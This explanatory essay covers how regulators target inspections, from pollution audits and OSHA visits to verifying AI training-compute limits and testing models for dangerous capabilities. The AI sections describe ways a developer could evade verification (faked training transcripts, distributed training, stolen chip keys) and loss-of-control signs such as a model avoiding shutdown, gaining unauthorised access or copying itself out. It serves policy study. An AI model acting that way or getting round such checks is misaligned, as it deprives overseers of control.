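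In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) report that doubling the inspections only slightly increased plants' compliance, and suspect that the random visits went to the wrong plants. An earlier version of the paper, from 2014, reports that the regulator cited plants in the treatment group for violations more than twice as often, but was no more likely to identify extreme polluters there, defined as plants emitting at least five times the legal limit.

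When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that these chosen visits reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. The experiment measured the weak effect of random visits directly, but the factor of three comes from a model of how the regulator uses what it knows, so that estimate is less certain. The researchers also concluded that the regulator had poor information about pollution, which means even the visits it chose often went to the wrong plants.

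Requiring the same minimum number of visits to every plant stops an inspector from quietly skipping a friend's factory, but in Gujarat it would have drawn inspections away from the worst polluters. This result might not apply to a more corrupt agency, where officials could use their freedom to choose which plants to visit to avoid the worst polluters.

### When factories choose and pay their auditors

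Gujarat also required many plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported the results to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose customers.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 plants, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check them, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

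Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution, even though the auditors had no power to punish them.

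The researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. Repeating the measurements was probably essential, since nobody can reward accuracy without a second reading to compare with the first. *Truth telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo's report for an organisation that funds evaluations, describes how Gujarat's regulator began changing its audit rules.

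Harvard Business School's *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* draws the same lesson for companies that rely on supplier audits. Clothing brands, for example, send "social auditors" to check whether factories offer decent working conditions. These auditors judge hours, wages, fire exits and treatment of workers, partly from records the factory keeps and interviews it may have rehearsed.

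*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit, when one of them had visited the factory before, and when the team had less experience or training. This evidence is weaker than that from the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned the auditors at random, and no engineer could repeat the measurement to check a factory's actual conditions. But if two teams would report different counts of violations at the same factory, at least one count is a poor guide to its conditions.

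In August 2012, auditors certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi under a well-known social standard. A few weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows.

Changing who pays an auditor may not make it independent if the party it audits can still give it unrelated contracts. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 paper on China, examines private firms that operate air pollution monitors in cities outside their home area. Some cities gave other contracts to the firm that ran their monitors, and recorded pollution dropped around the time of signing. A reform affected these contracts where city officials were young enough to be promoted, but not where they were 58 or older. This suggests that ambitious officials were buying better readings.

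### Cleaner air on monitoring days

Even an accurate instrument can give misleading results if people know when it is running. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets some air monitors operate only one day in six, on a schedule it publishes in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data to examine the air around such monitors on days when they were off.

The air was significantly dirtier on unmonitored days. A press account reposted in Law in Action's *When the Cat’s Away the Mice Pollute* reports a 1.6% difference. Weekday traffic can't explain it, because the six-day monitoring cycle rotates through every day of the week. The difference was largest when pollution was high and a city risked breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitoring days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the temporary reductions.

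A 1.6% gap is trivial for most places. If the five unmonitored days in every six are 1.6% dirtier than the monitored day, the true average is about 1.3% higher than the monitor shows. That difference matters to an area right at the limit, because the government can impose costly controls on an area that exceeds it. The American Economic Association reports that the largest gaps tend to occur in areas with a lot of mining or wood product manufacturing.

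Officials can also turn a monitor off on a day when it should be running. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) compared monitor shutdowns with public pollution alerts, which show when local officials expect bad air. One monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, collected a third fewer samples on alert days. The study tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and identified 14 metropolitan areas where groups of monitors showed a similar pattern.

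In September 2025 the EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) published an evaluation of whether air pollution was underreported, covering monitors that run once every three, six or twelve days. According to Mitchell Williams' *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring*, a law firm's summary, the evaluation uses "pollution gap" to mean the difference between average pollution on days when a monitor is on and days when it is off.

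Choosing monitoring days at random would help only if the monitors' operators kept the dates secret, and these operators often work for the governments that want clean readings. Monitors that run every day avoid this problem. In an interview with Resources, an environmental policy magazine, Zou described a better rule for missing data. If a power plant in the federal Acid Rain Program provides too little data, the EPA fills the gap with the highest recent value, so switching off the instrument makes the plant look worse. Very little data goes missing under this rule.

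### How effort ends up in the wrong places

Managers often make the problem worse by rewarding what they can count. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, modelled an employee who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. Paying more for a well-measured task encourages the employee to take time from the others. The employer may therefore do better to pay a fixed wage, even if it can measure one task well and the employee responds strongly to incentives.

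As a made-up example, suppose a safety inspector has 100 working days. A routine visit takes one day and prevents 0.1 injuries on average, while an investigation of dust exposure takes ten days and prevents three cases of lung disease. She could prevent 10 injuries with 100 routine visits, or 30 cases of disease with ten investigations. If her manager counts visits, the investigations score a tenth as high, even though they prevent three times as many cases of injury or disease.

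A 1979 article in the archive of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, similarly complained that OSHA inspectors had strong reasons to cite long lists of violations as proof that they were doing a good job. More than half of their visits were to small firms, which had less than a fifth of all serious injuries. With the extra visits in Gujarat, inspections and citations more than doubled but pollution hardly changed, which shows how misleading such counts can be. Testers of AI models have a similar incentive to favour questions that a computer can mark.

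Rules about equal treatment can also misdirect inspections. Nuclear inspectors spent much of their time in Canada, Germany and Japan because they applied the same standards to every plant, and the required minimum number of visits in Gujarat had a similar effect. These rules have a purpose, since a company that gets ten visits will want an explanation if its competitor gets none.

The number of violations found in a district depends partly on how often inspectors went there, so it can mislead an agency deciding where to go next. Suppose that 10% of workplaces in each of two districts break the rules. An agency makes 60 visits in the first district and 40 in the second, and finds six violations in the first and four in the second. If it divides next year's visits in proportion to these violations, it will again make 60 and 40, and will probably keep believing that the first district is worse.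 Comparing violations per visit, which are 10% in both districts, would avoid this mistake.

OSHA chose workplaces to inspect from lists based on employers' own reports, which were usually two years old. An employer that recorded every injury was therefore more likely to be inspected than one that hid them. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) describes inspectors finding many "sheep in wolves' clothing", employers that looked more dangerous than they were. It also describes them missing dangerous employers whose low injury rates were due to inaccurate reporting, and others whose hazards had not yet caused serious harm.

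Johnson and colleagues found little sign that employers deliberately reported rates just below the cutoff. Studies they cite suggest that employers report amputations quite accurately but chronic injuries and occupational illnesses less reliably. Underreporting is therefore probably a bigger problem for finding long-term hazards than for finding dangerous machines.

OSHA now tries to catch some false reports. According to Claims Journal (2025), its current programme can select workplaces that report injury rates markedly below the industry average or fail to submit their figures, as well as those with high or rising rates. Some workplaces with very low rates will be safe, so OSHA has to accept some wasted visits to check whether its main source of information is accurate.

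### Dividing one inspector between two sites

A simple model shows how much targeting can achieve and what happens when it goes wrong. An inspector divides one unit of effort between two sites. An undetected violation would do damage of 10 at the first site and 2 at the second. Her chance of detecting a violation at a site equals the share of effort she spends there, and the violator chooses whichever site suits him best.

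If she spends a share x at the first site, a violation there does expected undetected damage of 10 × (1 − x). At the second site, where she spends 1 − x, the figure is 2 × x. Moving effort towards one site reduces the damage there but increases it at the other, so she minimises the worst case by making the two equal:

10 × (1 − x) = 2 × x

This gives x = 10/12, or 0.83, leaving 0.17 for the second site. The worst-case expected damage is then 1.7. If she had split her effort equally, the violator could have chosen the first site and done expected damage of 5.

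But she may be wrong about which site is more dangerous. If she spends 0.83 of her effort at the site where a violation would do damage of 2, she has only 0.17 left for the other site, and the worst case rises to 8.3. The table also includes a compromise.

| Effort at the site she believes is more dangerous | Worst case if she is right | Worst case if she has them reversed | Average if she is right 90% of the time | Average if she is right 60% of the time |
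|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

An inspector who wants the best average result should put all her effort where she thinks it will do the most good, as long as her judgement is better than a coin toss. Dividing effort equally because she is unsure makes sense only if she cares more about avoiding the worst outcome than about the average. That can be reasonable if the worst outcome is an epidemic, but it is less reasonable for a labour inspector, who makes thousands of visits and can tolerate being wrong about some of them.

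Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, considered how an inspector such as the International Atomic Energy Agency should divide limited resources among several independent parties. They also considered how to deter every violation with the fewest resources, which can require a different division of effort from minimising damage.

Suppose that different parties own the two sites, that each would gain from a violation as much as everyone else would lose, and that each would lose 10 if caught. By the formula in the opening section, the inspector deters the first party if her chance of detecting a violation there exceeds 10/(10 + 10), or 50%, and the second if it exceeds 2/(2 + 10), or about 17%. She can therefore deter both with slightly more than two thirds of her effort. Equal shares, which looked bad in the table, would also deter both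 if she moved a tiny amount of effort to the first site, as would the split of 0.83 and 0.17 if she moved a tiny amount to the second.

If she had only 0.4 of a unit, she could not deter the first party at all. She would still catch some violations by concentrating on the first site, but she could prevent all of the second party's violations with 0.17 of a unit. The best way to divide her effort therefore depends on whether she is trying to catch violators or deter them, and on whether they know how likely she is to visit.

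### Why some visits should stay random

In the two-site model, the inspector's judgement is fixed. A real agency can find out how good its judgement is, but only if it sometimes inspects sites it doesn't suspect. Otherwise, it will never learn how many violations it is missing there.

Suppose an agency makes 1,000 visits a year and reserves 100 of them for sites chosen at random from those it considers safe. If 20% of its targeted visits find a serious violation, the targeting is working well if only two of the random visits do, but is only slightly better than chance if 15 do. A hundred visits give a rough estimate (15 violations are consistent with a true rate between about 9% and 24%), but that is enough to show that the agency is misjudging which sites are safe.

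California has inspected some high-hazard workplaces at random, in addition to its usual inspections after complaints and accidents. Researchers can't get an unbiased estimate of inspections' effect from the usual ones, as Toffel explained in a quote in Capital & Main. The random inspections reduced injury rates by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. OSHA used a lottery because its offices were short of staff, and this unintentionally provided similar information. Without the lottery, Johnson and colleagues would have found it much harder to show that OSHA could choose better which workplaces to inspect.

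Random visits also limit how much a violator can gain by learning how an agency chooses which firms to inspect. If the agency never visits firms with low reported injury rates, an employer can avoid inspection completely by hiding injuries. Even a small chance of a random visit makes hiding them riskier, provided that employers know about it and the penalty for false records is large.

In Gujarat, random visits found few of the worst polluters, which is a reason not to make too many visits random. For an agency that knows its sites well, choosing about a tenth of all visits at random seems a sensible starting point. A new agency, or one whose suspicions come mostly from companies' own reports, should choose more of its visits at random until it has better information.

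However many visits an agency makes at random, it will still miss hazards that its inspectors' checklist leaves out, such as silica dust.

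## Limits on large AI training runs: computing power as a stand-in for danger

Governments that worry about AI want to know how dangerous a model will be before anyone uses it, when there is no record of harm like the injury records a labour inspector can check. Developers create a model by training it, which means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Nobody can tell by looking at a data centre whether the resulting model will be able to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a bank. Several laws, and many proposals for international agreements, therefore start from the number of arithmetic operations that the training takes, which is easier to measure.

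This number is the model's training compute. The unit is the FLOP, a single operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For a typical language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens in the training data

Chinchilla, a model DeepMind described in 2022, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so its training took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

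### Why count arithmetic

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that a harmful model and a useful one need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. Code and data are easy to copy and hide. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes chips as easier to control because they are physical objects. A large training run uses thousands of specialised chips for months, along with a great deal of power, cooling and networking equipment. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

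Training compute is a somewhat valid proxy for danger, because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. But the relationship is loose, and Shavit notes that researchers can't yet reliably predict what a particular model will be able to do from the compute used to train it. Scher and Thiergart admit that they chose to study limits on large training runs partly because it is unclear how to classify AI development as dangerous or safe. Like the counting rules in missile treaties, a compute limit classifies a model without anyone examining what is inside.

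### What the legal thresholds trigger

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold that it considers risky.

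California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers must publish information about these models before release, report critical safety incidents to the state (usually within 15 days), and not punish employees who report catastrophic risks. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing those risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a developer would therefore have extra duties in Europe but none under these state laws.

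None of these laws bans a large training run, and all of them depend mostly on developers' own calculations. Those calculations may be good enough when the developer is a company that faces fines and has hundreds of employees who could contradict it. A government would want much better evidence before giving up its own training run because a rival had promised to do the same.

### Finding the chips

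Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four claims that inspectors would have to check:

- The developer really did the work it declared.
- That work complied with the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no hidden data centres.

Like a state choosing its path to a nuclear weapon, a violator will go for whichever claim the inspectors check worst.

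Owners would first declare the location and serial number of every AI chip. Inspectors would check a random sample, and cameras would show whether anyone moved chips out. Scher and Thiergart think such a register could be ready in less than a year, since it needs access more than new technology. New chips are fairly easy to track from the factory, but old ones are harder because companies have sold millions without any central record of where they went.

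Satellites can spot a large data centre under construction, but they are unlikely to show whether it contains AI chips. Scher and Thiergart think searching for secret sites might work if the sites that matter have more than 50,000 chips. A violator could spread a training run over several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each, and advances in training methods are making this easier.

Timing a chip's replies to signals from servers in known places could also help verify the chip's location. If a reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends its signal, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because nothing travels faster than light. Each chip signs its replies with a secret key, so a government that extracted the key could make a different chip reply in its place. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips secure enough for this are two to four years away.

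Methods for checking compliance differ in how much they depend on the suspected country's help. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts ten methods into three groups: those that need little or no access, such as intelligence gathering; those that need the country's permission; and those that need rules about the hardware itself. A register of chips needs permission, so if the country refused, other governments would have to rely on satellites and spying.

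### Checking a declared run

Knowing where the chips are doesn't show what they are calculating. Shavit proposed a way to find out, and most later proposals for sampling chips build on it. Software built into each chip would stop it briefly at random moments, save a copy of the weights held in its memory, and record a hash, which is a short digital fingerprint of that copy. Nobody can realistically produce different weights with the same hash, so the developer could not hide a violation later by swapping in a different copy.

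The developer would also keep a transcript of the training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights. When inspectors found a hash on a chip, the developer would have to supply the transcript of a run that produced the hashed weights. The same data and settings lead to almost the same weights each time, so the inspectors could check the transcript by repeating the calculation.

Repeating an entire training run would take as much computing power as the original, so inspectors would repeat only a sample. Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^25 FLOP into 1,000 segments and fakes 50 of them. Inspectors who repeat 50 segments at random have a 92% chance of including at least one fake. But this takes 5 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly as much as training Chinchilla took. If the developer fakes only one segment, the inspectors' chance of including it is 5%.

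To re-run training, inspectors would need a data centre that both they and the developer trusted. The inspectors would have to be sure that its chips gave correct results, and the developer would have to be sure that its model could not leak. Two runs on real hardware also never match exactly, so inspectors would have to accept small differences, which a developer might exploit. Baker and colleagues say that detecting fake transcripts needs further tests, some of which nobody has developed. Scher and Thiergart estimate that re-running is one to five years away.

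### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can examine a sample of the chips, because one incriminating copy of the weights is enough to expose a run. Shavit calculated how large the sample would need to be.

Suppose a rule limits training runs to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and a company owns 100,000 H100s, the leading Nvidia chip when Shavit wrote. At full speed, each H100 does about 8.64 × 10^19 operations a day. Weights saved before a run reaches the limit can't prove a violation, since the company might have stopped there. Shavit therefore calculated the chance of catching a run that uses at least twice the limit. Going from the limit to twice the limit takes about 115,000 chip-days, or 314 chips running for a year.

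Those 314 chips are 0.314% of the company's stock. Each saves a copy of its weights once every ten days on average, so in any 30-day period about 5% of them will happen to save none. A chip chosen at random therefore has a 0.298% chance of holding evidence. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one such chip, inspectors need n checks, where:

1 − (1 − 0.00298)^n = 0.9

This gives n = 771, or about 63 chips a month. Training faster would do almost nothing to help the company avoid detection. If it used 3,800 chips for one month instead of 314 for a year, nearly 4% of its chips would be involved, and that month's 63 checks would still have about a 90% chance of catching it.

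| Limit on training compute | Checks a year, 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3, 2020) | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | Too few chips to break the limit in a year | 60 | 6,020 |

As with the plutonium containers, a violator needs a fixed amount, in this case of computing power, so the inspection work grows with the total stock of chips. It also grows as the limit falls. Shavit estimated that catching training runs of about 10^25 FLOP worldwide would take about 232,000 checks a year if there were ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. At 1,000 checks per inspector, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

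The estimate assumes that every chip is on the list and saves genuine copies. Many older chips lack the security features this requires. Shavit also expected that some chips would have to be exempt at first, because nobody had a simple way to tell a chip training a model from one simulating the climate.

### Looking for undeclared work

Inspectors could also check that the declared work accounts for nearly everything the chips did. Power meters could show how heavily the chips had been used. If that was much more than the declared runs needed, the developer would have to explain the difference.

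Accounts of computing power don't balance exactly, just as accounts of material in a plutonium plant don't. To save memory, developers often make chips repeat some calculations during training. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a run officially took 10^25 FLOP while the chips did 1.5 × 10^25. A dishonest developer could claim repeated calculations that never took place and use the difference of 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold, for a secret run.

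Network taps would record a sample of the data that chips send one another, so inspectors could compare it with what the declared run should have produced. Baker and colleagues think some taps could be added to existing equipment, but that tapping all the traffic would require redesigning hardware next to the chips.

A cruder method is to limit data traffic between chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas chips that answer users' questions mostly need to send out text. If inspectors divided a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips with slow connections between the groups, the centre could keep serving users but would be nearly useless for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready within a year, and inspectors would not have to see any code. The limit would hamper some permitted uses, such as generating video,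 and better methods of training over slow connections could defeat it.

On-chip attestation would reveal the most about how chips had been used. A chip with secure boot runs only approved firmware, which could sign a certificate of everything the chip had done. But the chip's owner has unlimited time to tamper with it in private, and Baker and colleagues found that such protections have a mixed record at best. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. If the chips already in use turned out to be insecure, replacing four million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

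### The people who would know

Large training runs also involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Inspectors could interview these people, and an agreement could protect and reward those who reported violations.

If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a secret run, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94%. A government that wanted to cheat would pick a smaller and more loyal team. With 30 people, the chance would fall to 26% even if each person were still 1% likely to report the run. The team could shrink further as AI systems take over the engineering.

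Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification. Three rely on people (interviews, whistleblower programmes and national intelligence) and three on technology (features built into chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters combined with re-running computations). A full version of each layer could in principle check compliance by itself, so a violator would have to defeat all six. Baker and colleagues expect the layers based on people to need relatively little preparation, though nobody knows how reliable they would be. Violators could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

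| Method | Estimated time until ready | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Little preparation | A small, loyal team |
| Chip register and counts | Under 1 year | Older chips that nobody recorded |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Under 1 year | Training methods that need less communication |
| Re-running parts of a declared run | 1–5 years | Fake transcripts |
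| Chips that prove their location | 2–4 years | Stolen keys |
| Secure monitoring devices attached to chips | 2–5 years | Hidden flaws in the devices |

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated the times given in years, assuming that someone would do the work. Harack and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort.

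These two forecasts disagree less than they appear to. Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed the worst, including that developers could train large models across many small data centres and that inspectors would have to check secret military systems without learning any secrets. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace missing technology. For example, an inspector who is allowed to read the code doesn't need a tamper-proof chip to find out what is running. Whether verification is possible soon therefore depends a good deal on how much governments would let inspectors see.

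### The same ability for less computation

All of these methods would check how much computation a developer used, but not whether the limit is in the right place. The right limit changes every year because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation.

Estimates of this algorithmic progress vary from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things. Low estimates tend to describe improvements in the basic training method, while high ones tend to describe how little computing power a developer needs to match performance that someone else has already reached, for example by training on a stronger model's answers.

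| Yearly improvement | Compute needed two years later for an ability that first took 10^25 FLOP | H100s needed to do this in 100 days | Time for an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP to fall below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 1,157 | Never |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^24 | 129 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^23 | 32 | 15 months |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^21 | 1 | 7 months |

The chip counts are for H100s running at full speed, and real training runs need two or three times as many. Even so, if efficiency improved only threefold a year, a model that once needed an industrial data centre would need a few hundred chips two years later. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to work that uses thousands of chips for months, because monitoring anything smaller would be much more intrusive and require more precise instruments.

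Governments could lower the limit to keep up, but then they would need more inspectors. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls 6-fold each year, the limit would have to fall 36-fold in two years to cover the same ability. Shavit's figure of 232 inspectors would rise to about 8,400, even if nobody built another chip.

### Ability gained after the main training run

Ranking models by training compute can also put them in the wrong order. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker OpenAI model. OpenAI seems to have got more out of a smaller model by training it further after the initial run. A regulator who assumed that the larger run had produced the more dangerous model would have wrongly focused on GPT-4.5. Epoch expected later models to use more compute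 again, so the drop may be temporary.

A law can count the computation used in further training, and California's law includes it in the total. None of these thresholds includes the computation that a finished model does when people use it, which has grown quickly since developers began selling "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. Suppose a model finds a working way into a computer system in 2% of its attempts and can test whether each attempt has worked. If the user pays for 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%, with no change in the model's training compute.

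Scher and Thiergart accept most of this. They think the size of a training run is "unlikely to remain a sufficient proxy", partly because much of the danger may come from further training or from how people use existing models. Someone can also copy a finished model without doing a training run.

### Using the threshold as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold only has to pick out which models deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate its training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test, and small companies don't have to prove that they are harmless. Regulators can also revise the threshold on a schedule. The European Commission can change its threshold, and from 2027 a Californian agency must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions. Baker and colleagues suggest setting cautious thresholds and reassessing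 them regularly.

This is a good defence of the laws now in force. If a harmless model crosses the EU threshold, its developer has to do some testing and paperwork. If a treaty banned every run above that threshold, the developer could not build the model at all. Because a false alarm does far more harm under a ban, a proxy that is good enough for deciding which models to test may be much too rough for deciding which to forbid.

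The filter's misses are more serious, because regulators may never look closely at a dangerous model below the threshold. The EU's power to designate smaller models helps if the Commission learns about them. Regulators could also examine a random sample of models below the threshold, just as a labour inspectorate should visit some workplaces it thinks are safe.

Revising the threshold is also hard, because the direction it should move depends on what the regulator wants to cover. A regulator who wants to cover only the few most advanced models has to raise it as companies build larger data centres, while one who wants to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability has to lower it as training becomes more efficient. The "first filter" argument works best for the most advanced models, which Shavit thought might be the most dangerous. Baker and colleagues add that governments could use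 the time before an ability spreads to prepare defences. For an ability that first took 10^26 FLOP, the table above suggests that a threshold of 10^25 would give them between seven months and about two years.

### What monitoring gives away

To check whether a run stayed below a limit, inspectors may need to know how many chips a country has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. This information would also show a rival how quickly the country could build a better model. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that the usual trade-off between transparency and security is worse for AI because each attempt to fix one side damages the other.

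He imagines an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain size in advance. A government that fears espionage restricts what inspectors can see. The restrictions leave more doubt about whether it is complying, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks reveal more, so the fear of espionage grows. Better analysis software would help spies as well as inspectors, as it would under the Biological Weapons Convention. A technically better monitor could therefore make an agreement less likely.

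Engineers have a partial answer to this. In most of the designs above, sensitive data would go into a sealed computer and only a short result would come out. A single yes or no each week can carry at most 52 bits a year, far too little to steal a model. Daley doubts this is enough. Rivals could combine the results with satellite images, job advertisements and records of power use, and cooperative safeguards don't limit what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere. In his example, the declarations themselves would reveal when each country was training its largest models, and no filter can remove that information because the agreement exists to provide it.

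Daley recommends letting the inspected country audit what inspectors collect and keep, and having both sides test the monitoring equipment before they take up fixed positions. He expects this to slow the cycle without ending it. He also thinks monitoring training compute is defensible in the near term, although compute is not "a permanent proxy". His argument depends on both governments wanting early warning of each other's progress. If one believed that a small lead would let it win permanently, it would have little reason to warn its rival.

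### Washington and Beijing

The two governments have only just begun to talk about this. Beijing announced a new dialogue on AI as a formal result of the presidents' summit in May 2026, but Washington had not done so when Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* appeared. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two governments to use their September meeting to gain time for work on controlling AI.

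On 25 September the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An incident channel lets one government warn the other that something has gone wrong. This is much less demanding than declaring training runs, which would require each government to tell the other where its chips are.

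Researchers have gone further than the governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by a group of Chinese and Western authors, examines how to turn goals for AI governance into concrete claims that the United States and China could check. It discusses three approaches that could work together: oversight, proofs, and checks built into the computing infrastructure. The paper describes some of these mechanisms as more mature than others and calls for more research and testing, as well as talks with public authorities and companies.

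Turning a goal into a claim that inspectors can check usually means promising less. "We are not building a dangerous model" has no agreed test, and it raises the same problem that Iraq faced, because it claims that something doesn't exist anywhere. Inspectors could use a chip register, saved copies of weights and some re-running of the training to check the claim that "these twelve data centres did no undeclared training run above 10^26 FLOP between January and June". But that claim doesn't cover any other data centre, or a dangerous model that took only 10^25 FLOP to train.

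## Tests of AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour

A regulator can know how much computing power a model will take before anyone trains it. Once the model exists, testers can ask it to break into a computer or explain how to grow a virus, and see whether it can. These tests are much closer to what the laws are about than a measure of computing power is. But someone still has to decide which tasks count as dangerous and what score is too high, and those decisions sometimes affect the result more than the model does.

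### Turning legal terms into tests

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess "systemic risk", and the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how they can do it. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the Code must always assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

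The Code leaves each developer to decide how much risk is acceptable and to write its own framework, which divides each risk into tiers. Before release, the developer identifies the risks, analyses them (partly by testing the model) and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that the tiers must be measurable and defined by what a model can do, so a company has to choose its limits in advance rather than at the moment of release. This constrains each company, but two companies can still choose different limits.

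"Loss of control" is probably the hardest of the four risks to test for. The term appears in a Californian law, a US Senate bill and several companies' policies, according to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) note in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* that people use it for anything from an AI system copying itself out of a company's computers to a gradual loss of human influence over society. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* breaks it down into observable signs, such as a model avoiding shutdown or gaining unauthorised access. A tester can build a task around either sign, but no such task would detect a gradual loss of influence, which would happen over years and mostly through people's own choices.

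OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds for what its models can do. In version 2, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It reaches the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it lets the company make a new generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. OpenAI could measure the speed of progress, but only after the acceleration had been under way for months. To get an earlier warning, testers have to use a proxy, such as how well the model writes software.

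### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Psychologists faced a similar problem when they began testing personality, which nobody can observe directly. They used the term "construct validity" for how well a test score supports claims about what the test is supposed to measure. Arms inspectors want the same kind of validity from a proxy.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, one popular benchmark measures "multi-step mathematical reasoning" with school word problems, scored by whether the model's final answer is correct.

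About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for instance, has no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. More than a quarter took at least some of their questions from sources that happened to be available, which can bias the results. For example, if a benchmark reuses an exam that students sit without calculators, the numbers in its questions will be easy to work with, so a good score won't show that a model can handle harder ones.

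Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If a model answers 70 out of 100 questions correctly, its true success rate on questions of that kind could easily be anywhere from 60% to 78%. A developer whose limit was 75% could not tell from this result whether the model had exceeded it.

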